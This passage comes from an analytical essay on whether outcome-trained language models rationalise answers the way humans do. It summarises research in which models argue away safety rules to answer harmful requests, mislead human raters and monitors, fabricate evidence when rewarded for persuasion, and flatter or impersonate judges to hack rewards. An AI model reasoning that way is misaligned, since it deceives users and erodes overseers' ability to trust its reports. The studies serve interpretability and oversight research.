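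The push also depends on how often the model already derives. If it derives only 1% of the time, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, and the push on the hard problem is 25 times weaker than if it derived half the time. A model may therefore be slow to learn a much better way of reasoning that it rarely tries.

Real models have more than two styles. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding final answers teaches models to guess and then check the guess, because this is always better than giving up and an answer earns the same reward whether the model searched for it or derived it. Checking a guess is useful, unlike defending it, but someone who reads the final solution as a derivation will be misled about how the model found the answer.

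### Problems that don't need the chain

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* provides evidence about the easy case by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle with rewards for right answers only. The causal importance of the model's chains of thought to its answers fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended close to zero on 18 of the 40.

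They also trained models to answer the same puzzles with no reasoning at all. These models did about as well as the reasoning models on tasks where the chains had become both unimportant and too vague for an outside checker to use. On the other tasks, the reasoning models scored 18 percentage points higher on average. This roughly matches the calculation, since the reward can't improve a chain that the model doesn't need.

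But reasoning could have helped on some of the tasks where it was neglected. On eight tasks where the chains had become nearly irrelevant, the researchers showed the model worked solutions by a stronger model before rewarding answers. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without these examples but reached 50% to 63% with larger numbers of them, and the answers came to depend much more on the reasoning. These tasks weren't easy in the sense used in the table. The model had apparently been writing useful reasoning too rarely for the reward to strengthen it.

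Developers can also reward a model directly for relying on its chain of thought. When the researchers added a bonus for answers that depended on the chain, the dependence increased and accuracy stayed about the same.

Other parts of training can have the opposite effect. Developers often penalise a model for writing too differently from how it wrote before. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* mentions a 2026 experiment by Sid Black and colleagues in which such penalties made chains of thought unfaithful. Presumably the penalty kept the reasoning looking ordinary while the reward changed the answers.

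### Training towards a fixed conclusion

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) tested what happens when the reward favours a conclusion regardless of the arguments. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, such as one asking how to rob a bank. In two others, the model chose between a safe and a risky option, and they rewarded one version for always recommending the safe option and another for always recommending the risky one. The last two settings did the same with a payoff now and a larger one later.

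For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each with reasoning and an answer. Howe and Carroll picked the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts and trained the model to write more like the best and less like the worst. They did this ten times. The method differs in detail from the policy gradient above, but it also assigns a single score to the reasoning and answer together. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, they did not reward or penalize the reasoning directly.

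They then gave the models new questions, along with written principles that contradicted the training. A model trained to prefer immediate payoffs, for example, was given principles that favoured long-term benefit. As training progressed, all five versions followed the principles less, and more of their reasoning twisted the principles or played them down. One model justified taking an immediate payoff by saying of the alternative, "I may not even need it in a year". Another argued that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism.

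The model trained on safe choices found ways around principles that favoured risk, and the model trained on risky choices found ways around principles that favoured safety. The result therefore can't be due to one option being easier to defend.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (entirely genuine) to 5 (entirely motivated). To check its ratings, one of the researchers rated 50 randomly chosen examples from the setting in which a model trained on "now" had to follow principles favouring "later". The two scores matched in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46. In one case, one rater gave a 1 and the other a 5. The agreement is good, but the check covered only one setting, and the researcher knew what the study was looking for. Such reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. A small model caught some violations when it saw only the answers,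 but approved them after reading the reasoning.

The main version of the test made motivated reasoning more likely because, in the four settings with choices, the instructions asked the model to say what it thought the right answer was before going through the principles. Howe and Carroll also tried simply telling the models to follow the principles. The models then obeyed more often, but in most settings their motivated reasoning still increased with training, though less smoothly.

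Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, on one small model, with questions that it could answer without a chain of thought. The conflict was also artificial, because every training example rewarded behaviour that the later principles forbade. They say they don't know what would happen if only 5% of the examples did so, which would be closer to what a developer might do by accident.

They also distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. If a model really does reach its answer through a biased reading of its principles, a chain of thought that contains that reading is faithful. These experiments don't show whether the models had settled on their answers before they began to write.

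### Models that have rules to argue away

A model can write justifications even if its training never rewarded a chain of thought. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Chua and colleagues trained models on malicious answers without any reasoning. When later allowed to reason, the models rationalised their misbehaviour. The policy gradient for the chain can't explain this, because there were no chains to reward. Perhaps training changed which answers the models tended to give, and their general habit of writing coherent text produced reasons to match.

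*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found rationalisations in models trained on narrow kinds of bad behaviour, and tentatively attributes them to harmless habits from earlier training that were still active. If so, the stronger these habits are, the more excuses a model should write when a reward leads it to misbehave.

Khursheed and colleagues found just that in a larger reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. They first taught some copies of it a set of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded these copies and the original model for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. In the original model, the share of disguised requests that got harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The copies taught the rules had reached 60% by then, and had nearly caught up after 120 steps.

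In their reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers, the copies with rules argued that the rules didn't apply. One said that a shiv was "just a small weapon", and another that using stolen credit cards was a "non-lethal crime". The original model argued like this before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary maths problem. Giving the models a reason for the rules made little difference.

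Reward arithmetic alone could produce this pattern, even if the model has no motive to excuse itself. With more than two styles, the push on each is its share of attempts multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose a model has just learned a rule, and 90% of its chains cite the rule and refuse, 8% cite it and argue it away, and 2% never mention it. If only harmful answers earn a point, the average reward is 0.10. The push is then 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.072 towards arguing the rule away and 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 towards ignoring it. Both styles earn the same reward, but the excuses grow faster because they started out more common. A model whose chains seldom mention the rule would more often learn to ignore it.

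This experiment improves on Howe and Carroll's because the models had learned the rules in training rather than first seeing them in a prompt. The reward was still contrived, since half of the training requests carried the maths disguise, and the researchers tested only one model. Models also sometimes break rules without making excuses. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Colognese and Ward on models that had learned to oppose cheating and then learned to cheat. These models showed more motivated reasoning, but they also cheated more often without mentioning it in their reasoning.

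### Rewards for approval, persuasion and correctness

In the experiments above, the reward did not depend on anyone finding the chain of thought convincing. Developers also reward text for its effect on a reader, which is closer to what Mercier and Sperber think shaped human reasoning. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgements of whether an answer was right. For questions, they used one reward based on general chatbot preferences and another on judgements of this particular task. For programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests, because people usually check programs that way.

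People then had three minutes to judge each answer to a question, or ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Wrong answers people accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

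The trained models' answers were hardly any more likely to be correct. The models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers, picked out supportive passages, and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed human-written tests more often. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded answers for actually being correct, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

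People judged the arguments about the passages as part of the model's answers, not as private reasoning. So the experiment shows that rewarding a model for people's approval can improve its case for a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that this changes how the model finds its answers.

Rewarding persuasion alone has a stronger effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) had small models prosecute cases from the records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each model got a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade another model, acting as a juror, to convict. The reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction. When the juror began at 10%, one of the models raised this probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards. Its invented claims also rose from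 about one per case to more than six.

Wei and colleagues then asked the models whether invented claims were true. Versions from later in training mistook more of the same claims for real evidence. But this confusion doesn't seem to explain most of their misleading tactics, because training the models to spot fabrications almost perfectly barely reduced their use of those tactics. The models also didn't always justify what they did. When the prompt listed forbidden tactics, they recognized in their reasoning which ones were forbidden, but used them in their speeches anyway. Deducting points for such tactics cut their use by more than half, but also reduced persuasiveness somewhat.

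*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) similarly found that when extra training made models more persuasive in political conversations, it also tended to make their claims less accurate.

A listener is harder to fool when someone else can point out the speaker's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind by training a much more capable model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on maths problems with three kinds of reward. When the model only had to convince a weaker model acting as judge, its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. Its solutions increasingly contained remarks that impersonated the judge. When a critic could attack each solution before the judge decided, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level.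 Rewarding correct answers directly gave an accuracy of 77.3%.

The same model also played the critic, which earned points when the judge rejected the solution. In early trials, the critic beat nearly every solution by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations. A dishonest critic can therefore still keep a speaker more honest, but only if the judge detects enough of its tricks. Kenton and colleagues also warn that the judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on questions that, unlike maths problems, have no definite answer.

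Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, cite Mercier and Sperber and argue for rewarding persuasion. They say a model rewarded for the truth can just memorise answers, while one that has to persuade must construct arguments that also work on new questions. In their experiments, two debaters read a story and defended opposite answers to a question about it, before a judge who hadn't read the story. Reedi and colleagues changed the debaters' instructions rather than retraining the models. Over 20 rounds, they dropped the worst instructions and had a model write variations on the best. One version kept the instructions that won the most debates, and the other kept those that most helped the judge find the right answer.

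Debaters lost less accuracy on new questions when their instructions had been selected for persuasion rather than truth. The difference was as large as 14 percentage points, and it favoured persuasion in 83% of the combinations of model size and number of questions. But some contests used as few as three questions, and instructions chosen for getting three answers right can be expected to do worse on others. With 100 questions and a medium-sized model, selecting for truth had a slight advantage. A smaller drop also doesn't guarantee a higher score, although the instructions selected for persuasion often did at least as well on the new questions.

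These results don't contradict Wen's or Wei's, because each debater faced an opponent who had read the same story and could expose a false claim. Even so, in the last two rounds of one contest, instructions to deceive overtook instructions to argue rationally. Reedi and colleagues accept that rewarding persuasion alone can encourage deception, and suggest also rewarding truth.

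## Tests of whether a model's answer comes before its reasoning

Whether a chain of thought is faithful is a separate question from whether it did any work in producing the answer.

Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds that an expert thinks the answer is B. One model writes "the expert is probably right, so B". It may have settled on B before writing anything, but its chain of thought is faithful. Another model looks for arguments for B because of the expert's opinion, and answers B only because it finds some. If its chain never mentions the expert, the chain is unfaithful, even though the arguments in it affected the answer. A faithful chain can also be motivated, as Howe and Carroll pointed out.

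### Planted hints

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues biased models towards particular answers, for instance through the worked examples in a prompt. The models changed their answers and wrote explanations that didn't mention the bias. In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with hints on models trained to reason, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and measured how often the models mentioned a hint they had used. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives the rate they found as 25% to 39%, while *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) puts it below 20%.

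These experiments test faithfulness, and they don't show when the model settled on its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of this inside three small models. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and sorted nearly all the responses into three classes:

- **Motivated:** the model gave a different answer without the hint, and switched to the hinted one.
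- **Resistant:** the model kept its original answer, which was not the hinted one.
- **Aligned:** the model chose the hinted answer with or without the hint.

The hint was an expert's suggestion, a tag marking the correct choice, or an answer the researchers had placed in the model's earlier turn. Answers placed in the model's turn were the most effective hints, which fits Kumaran's finding that Gemma 3 tended to keep an earlier answer when that answer was visible.

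A reader can't easily tell a motivated chain from an aligned one, because both argue for the hinted answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore trained probes, small programs that learn to predict something from a model's internal activity. Before the chain began, the probes distinguished motivated responses from all others with an AUC of 65% to 82%. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random motivated response above a random other one, so guessing would give 50%.) These early probes distinguished motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole chain.

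So some of the tendency to follow a hint is present before the reasoning starts. But the probes may have partly detected that a model was unsure of the answer, and an unsure model might follow a hint however it reasoned. The models followed hints most often on common-sense questions and resisted them most often on algebra problems, where they could work out the answer.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also tried to read the hinted option from the activity in one model, Qwen-3-8B. When the hint came from an expert, their accuracy was 99% at the start of the chain, barely above chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But they could also read the hint at the end of chains whose answers didn't follow it, so finding it there doesn't show that the model relied on it.

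### Contradictory answers and working backwards

Models can justify a biased answer even when the prompt contains no hint. Cox and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes leaned systematically towards "yes" or "no" and wrote chains that supported the contradictory answers. Random mistakes wouldn't produce a consistent lean. But the bias might act through the chain. For example, a model might recall one size for a lake in the first chain and a different size in the second, then reason correctly from each.

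Circuit tracing can test whether a model's answer comes before its reasoning, because it follows how one part of the model's internal activity affects another. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used it on a model whose user had suggested an answer, and found that the model worked backwards to choose an intermediate step that would lead to that answer. A pupil does the same if she finds the answer 4 at the back of the book, knows that the last step is to multiply by 5, and writes 0.8 on the line above. This is unusually direct evidence of justification, but a traced example can't show how often models do this.

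### Removing the chain

Researchers can also test whether a chain did any work by removing it. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turn this into a score. If p is the probability of the model's answer after its chain, and q is the probability of the same answer when the model is told not to think, then

necessity = (log p − log q) ÷ −(log p + log q).

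The score is 0 if the chain makes no difference and approaches 1 as q approaches 0. A chain that raises the answer's probability from 25% to 90% scores 0.86. However, the score is misleading when the model is nearly certain of the answer without the chain. A chain that raises the probability from 99% to 99.9% scores 0.82, although it adds only 0.9 percentage points.

Cox and colleagues tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. When they replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They then tried to predict each answer with a probe of the model's activity just before the chain began. They averaged this activity over questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for "no". They scored each new question by how closely its activity pointed in the resulting direction.

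The table averages their results over the five models:

| Task | Accuracy gained from the chain | AUC before the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | +1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | +9.4 points | 0.91 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | +9.7 points | 0.75 |

On the two tasks where the chain barely helped, the answers could be predicted almost perfectly in advance. On the logic task, the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. But the chain helped nearly as much with sport, where the answers were much easier to predict than on the logic task. Within the logic results, the answers were easier to predict when the chain helped more. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its chain (24 points) and had the most predictable answers, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least predictable.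 Perhaps the smaller model's chains often changed its answers without improving them.

A model can also change an answer that was readable before its reasoning began. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's chain of thought with one containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. Cox and colleagues call the early answers "pre-committed", which seems too strong given how often a misleading chain changed them.

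### Steering a model towards another answer

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction they had found affected the answer by adding it to the model's activity while the model wrote, a technique called steering. Steering in this direction changed answers more often than steering by the same amount in unrelated directions.

Some steered models made up facts to fit the new answer, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. For example, a model judging a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi wrote that he was a basketball player. In other cases the model's premises were true but its answer didn't follow from them.

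The confabulations look like rationalizations, but steering might have made the model write the false statement about Messi, and the model might then have drawn its conclusion from that. In that case, the chain of thought would have led to the answer, starting from a false premise. Cox and colleagues point out that this can't explain the answers that didn't follow from their premises. But they were still steering when the model wrote its final answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest that future experiments stop steering before the answer.

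Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran a similar experiment on two small reasoning models, which had to decide whether to use a tool such as a weather service. Probes could predict the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the models wrote their first word of reasoning. Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. Steering in a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

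In one example, a user asked the model Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool controlled the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, it decided that it should set the volume to 100. Two other models judged how Qwen3-4B's reasoning had changed. On one test, they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had made it use a tool. In 53 of these it had invented facts or user wishes, and in the other five it had noticed an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds. When steered away from tools, it more often hesitated at length.

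Some of these decisions are easy, which makes the early predictions less striking. If no tool fits the request, a model will probably not use one, whether it decides before reasoning or because of it. The steering results are better evidence that something present at the start influences the decision. But researchers interfered with the models to get those results, so they don't show how often models invent facts otherwise, just as Evans and Wason's experiment didn't show how often people defend solutions they weren't given.

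### Answers that take shape during the chain

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that models often work out their answers as they write. He had Qwen 2.5 3B solve 200 school maths problems, interrupting it after each step to ask for an answer. The model was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the full chain. Of the problems it eventually solved, it could answer only 3.5% after the first step. The figure for the 7-billion-parameter version was 4.1%.

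Garcia also found a flaw in earlier studies that put mistakes into a chain to see which steps mattered. Many of the chains ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Putting mistakes in the last third of these chains reduced the 3B model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line before adding the mistakes, accuracy fell by only 4 points. The earlier method had therefore mostly detected where the answer appeared in the text rather than where the model needed to calculate.

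In another of Garcia's experiments, the 3B model read chains with faulty reasoning but a correct final line, and answered correctly 95% of the time. When the reasoning was sound but the final line was wrong, it answered correctly only 40% of the time. So a model can calculate step by step when writing a chain and still mostly copy the last line when reading one.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) offers further evidence against the answer coming before the reasoning, from a medical model trained on another model's chains of thought. If the model were justifying an answer it had already chosen, that answer should be highly probable before and throughout the chain, but the results showed the opposite. This rules out the simplest form of rationalization for that model, although its reasoning could still have been biased in other ways.

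### When a model has an answer ready

These results are compatible if models settle on an answer early mainly when a question is easy for them. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The study compared a test that mostly requires recall (MMLU) with graduate-level science questions that take several steps (GPQA-Diamond). At each point in a chain of thought, one method predicted the model's final answer from its internal activity, while a second model tried to tell from the text alone whether the chain had reached an answer.

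On the recall questions, the answer could often be predicted from the model's internal activity from the start, well before it could be predicted from the text. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe was over 90% confident of its answer throughout. On the science questions, both methods started near chance and improved together. The difference in their rates of improvement fell from 0.417 on recall to 0.012 on science for DeepSeek-R1, but only from 0.435 to 0.227 for GPT-OSS.

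Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found a similar pattern in a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. They translated its internal activity into words using two methods, and looked for the eventual answer before the reasoning began. The table covers only questions that the model answered correctly:

| Kind of question | Right answer was the top word | A plausible wrong answer was |
|---|---|---|
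| Recalling one fact | 89–92% | At most 5% |
| Combining two facts | 39–43% | At most 5% |
| Deducing or tracking changes | 53–63% | At most 5% |
| Ordering objects from clues | 5–7% | 16–20% |

On harder questions, a model may still settle on an answer well before it stops writing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) studied chains that had improved the model's answer and found that the answer usually became stable abruptly, often after a single sentence. This happened 13% to 23% of the way through the chain for Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% of the way through for gpt-oss-20b. The timing depended more on the model's family than on the difficulty of the questions. Garcia's result doesn't conflict with this, because he counted an answer as early only if the model had it after the first step.

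In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning after first reaching their final answer. Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the answer, but when they altered half of the numbers in it, 28% of the answers changed. Later text that leaves the answer unchanged can also be a real check, as when someone checks a sum and finds no mistake.

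A model can also have a wrong answer ready. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Letting it reason at length helped very little. Another model, trained to answer questions about internal activity, usually detected "walk" in Qwen3-8B's activity before the recommendation appeared, including in five of the six examined responses that ended in "drive". This is only one question and a few responses, but it suggests that early commitment goes with having an answer that seems obvious, and that the chain of thought is unnecessary only if that answer is right.

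### What probes and small models can't show

Information inside a model may play no part in its answer. Zahedi and colleagues showed this with questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Texas" was readable in the model's activity both at the word "Dallas" and at the end of the question. When they swapped in another state at the city's name, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of cases. The same swap at the end of the question worked in at most 8%. They didn't run this test on their step-by-step questions, so the 89–92% in the table shows that the answer was available but doesn't establish that the model ignored its chain.

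A probe's failure to find an answer is also weak evidence that there isn't one. Boppana and colleagues got near-chance results with simple probes that read one point in the text, and succeeded only with probes that combined information from many points.

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and their results may not carry over to the strongest current models. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, larger models' answers to the same recall questions could be read earlier. Today's best models may therefore have answers ready for many problems that small models have to work out, although people also give them much harder problems. Other effects weaken with size. When Garcia followed sound reasoning with a wrong final line, Qwen 2.5 7B copied the wrong answer every time, but the 32B version did so only 1% of the time. Training may matter too, since Cox and colleagues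 had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried.

Few of these studies compare a model before and after training on outcomes. According to Boppana and colleagues, Chen's team found that reinforcement learning at first made chains more faithful, but never completely faithful. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares an untrained version of a model with one trained for accuracy. The model decides whether to intervene and names the kind of intervention needed, and the paper examines cases where it named the wrong kind. In the untrained version, a probe matched the model's stated choice 26% of the time before the chain and 40% at the end, so the model seems to have formed its explanation while writing. In the trained version, the probe matched the stated choice 51% of the time at both points. That is what you would expect if the reward had moved the choice ahead of the reasoning, but the probe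 didn't match the stated choice significantly more often than the correct one at either point.

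## Where the comparison between people and trained models holds and where it fails

Natural selection and outcome training both preserve whatever worked before, so both can produce results that nobody intended. People could have evolved to look for one-sided arguments without deciding to, and a model can learn to justify a rewarded conclusion even if no developer asked it for justifications. The comparison is strongest on this point and weaker on what counted as working in each case.

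| | People, on the argumentative theory | Model rewarded for right answers | Model rewarded for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A listener accepts the claim | The final answer is correct | A reader likes the response |
| Effect of a bad argument | The listener may reject the claim | None, if the answer is right | The reader may mark it down |
| Cost to the judge of a mistake | A bad decision | None | Usually none |
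| Effect on later arguments | Listeners stop trusting people who mislead them | None | Usually none |
| Source of objections | Someone who disagrees | The model itself | The reader, if they notice a problem |

### Who plays the listener

Mercier and Sperber argue that listeners shaped reasoning because they could refuse to be convinced. A program that checks only for the answer "E and 7" can't reject a bad argument, because it doesn't examine the argument. Mathematical proof checkers are closer to human listeners because they examine every step, but eloquence has no effect on them. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* adds that a proof checker evaluates only the finished proof, not the search that led to it.

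Other judges can fill the listener's role if they read the model's reasons and their verdicts change the model. A human grader who sees only the answer doesn't fill it. A preference model (a second model that learns to predict which responses people like) does, but only for the text it reads. If developers hide the chain of thought from it, the pressure to persuade acts directly on the visible explanation and affects the chain only insofar as the chain helps produce that explanation. Users also fill this role when a company trains on their ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

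A model's excuses can also persuade a reader even if the model was never trained to persuade. Howe and Carroll never rewarded their models for misleading a small monitor, but the models' reasoning misled it anyway. The reasoning misled a more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in at most 2 of 60 cases, however long the models had been trained.

Human listeners also have something to lose when a bad argument persuades them. Mercier and Sperber cite a 1979 experiment in which Petty and Cacioppo gave students strong or weak arguments for a new compulsory exam. Argument strength mattered much more to students who would have to sit the exam. A preference model loses nothing when it rates a bad argument highly. It also stays the same until developers retrain it, while the model it rates keeps learning to get higher ratings. In the arms race that Mercier and Sperber describe, both sides improve.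 This difference may help explain why approval rose but accuracy did not in Wen's experiments.

### Reputation, interests and judging your own case

People usually meet their listeners again, so someone who lies about the meat going bad will find it harder to convince the others next time. Training usually scores each attempt separately, so a misleading argument doesn't lower the scores of later ones. Companies have reputations, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but this corrected the whole model after its release and didn't teach it which arguments had made people trust it less.

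People also have lasting interests. Sarah will dislike a long commute next month as much as she does today. Musi and colleagues argue against treating models as human-like arguers partly because human knowledge involves a stake in its consequences. But a model can consistently argue in one direction without having a stake. Howe and Carroll's model trained on immediate payoffs kept recommending them on new questions, although it never received any money. A trained tendency like this can bias arguments much as an interest does. However, Sarah's interest would end if she got a job nearer home, whereas the model keeps its tendency until someone retrains it.

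Another difference is that the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, often have to both produce an argument and judge it. A person thinking alone also has to do both, but in a discussion other people can judge the argument.

Criticism can help even when the critic and the solver share weights. In the Google DeepMind experiment, they were the same model with different rewards, and accuracy still improved. Khullar's models also judged their own code more accurately in a new conversation. Different rewards or a fresh context can therefore provide some of the benefit of a second person's criticism, but they can't correct a false belief that both copies share.

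### Working an answer out and defending it

Mercier and Sperber think people often have an intuition first and look for reasons afterwards. A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, and the chain can be the calculation itself. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* notes that models can combine several facts when they write down the intermediate results, but fail when they have to combine them internally. If you remove such a chain, the model can no longer find the answer, whereas the man with the keys would have looked in the same place even without the reasons he gave.

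The experiments with probes suggest that a model may already have the answer to an easy problem before it starts writing, so reasoning that appears before an answer didn't necessarily produce it. People also write things down to work them out. Hardly anyone can multiply two four-digit numbers without paper, and nobody would call the working a rationalization. The important distinction, for both people and models, is therefore between problems that need written working and problems that don't.

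Mercier and Sperber's theory is about giving and judging reasons. The carried digits in a written addition aren't an attempt to convince anyone, even though a checker could use them as an argument that the total is right. A long chain of thought may contain pages of calculation and one sentence explaining away an awkward instruction. The theory applies much more to that sentence than to the calculation, which limits what the comparison between people and trained models can show.

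*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* argues for a closer likeness. The same network writes both the chain of thought and the answer, so the chain is the same process applied to reasons, not the deliberate System 2 supervising a fast System 1 that developers often describe. Mercier and Sperber describe human reasoning similarly, as intuition about reasons. This is a real likeness in how reasoning works, but it doesn't show that the purpose of either kind of reasoning is persuasion.

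### Hard problems without a challenger

The theory expects people to reason poorly alone, but models now solve some very hard problems without anyone arguing with them. One is the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, the line through its poles stays in place. Similarly, every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space maps some line into itself. The problem asks whether something like this holds in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, where lengths and angles still make sense. Specifically, it asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable space of this kind maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself.

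The Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, describes a five-page paper that Anthropic posted on 2 December 2026, signed by its model Claude. The paper gives a negative answer to the invariant subspace problem. An internal research model had found the proof on 14 November by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the writing.

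*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) ran the formal version of the proof through three separate checkers, and all accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem, which a proof checker can't establish by itself. The auditors also tested dropping the word "closed", which makes the claim false, and the proof no longer passed.

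This shows that a reasoner with no opponent can do extremely well, so solitary thought can't be weak for all reasoners. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* likens consulting a model to failed solitary reasoning, and that comparison is too broad if it covers problems like this one. This doesn't refute a theory about human evolution, since Claude didn't evolve among human listeners.

A defender of the theory could reply that the model did not really work alone. On 5 November, while working on the proof, it read a construction from a recent OpenAI result on a more modest version of the problem, and its paper credits that result. Mercier and Sperber similarly argue that supposedly solitary human geniuses depend on exchange with their peers. But reading someone else's work gives you ideas, whereas according to the theory, groups succeed because people reject each other's bad arguments.

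A better reply is that models may already have been challenged during training. Developers train them on many problems where a checker rejects wrong answers, and a model can carry the resulting habits into problems it works on alone. Something similar happens to people. Mercier and Sperber cite early studies in which people gave superficial arguments to an experimenter who never challenged them. But in a 1997 study by Deanna Kuhn and her colleagues, people gave better arguments about a topic after they had debated it.

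The history of the problem also shows what peers contribute. In 2013 the mathematicians Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes. A gap was found within days, and they withdrew the paper when they couldn't close it. A formal proof checker would have rejected a proof with such a gap, and detecting gaps is the part of a colleague's work that it does best.

If checking is what matters, models should do worse where nothing can check them reliably. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes "a growing chasm" between performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and performance on open-ended ones. It reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers by leading AI agents. This gap fits the explanation, but open-ended tasks also tend to be longer and messier, and good examples of them may be scarcer.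 To separate these causes, researchers could give agents a good critic during open-ended work and see whether it helps more than the same amount of extra time.

Evans's suggestion that people's ability to argue came to be used for thinking alone fits trained models rather well. Models learn from human writing to produce arguments, and rewards for right answers then adapt that ability to solving problems. Training has evidently taken this adaptation much further in mathematics than evolution did in people.

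Finding a proof is still not the same as convincing people or helping them understand it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* quotes Grant Sanderson's remark that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem". The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since written a step-by-step explanation of Claude's construction for human readers.

### Copied or selected

A model that writes a justification may be copying people, whose writing is full of excuses and one-sided arguments. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* conjectures that human text overrepresents these, because people write down their justifications but hardly ever the inferences they use to recognise a face or sense that a proof is wrong. A model trained on this text would produce justifications even if training had never rewarded them.

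Rewards can only act on what a model already writes, so copying and selection may both be involved. Suppose a developer repeatedly keeps the attempts that earn a reward and trains the model to write like them. Ideally, each round changes the odds that a chain justifies a guess, rather than deriving the answer, as follows:

new odds = old odds × (success rate when justifying ÷ success rate when deriving).

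With the made-up success rates from the earlier example, rewarding one fixed conclusion doubles the odds each time (1.0 ÷ 0.5), while rewarding right answers to hard problems multiplies them by 0.375 (0.3 ÷ 0.8). After four rounds:

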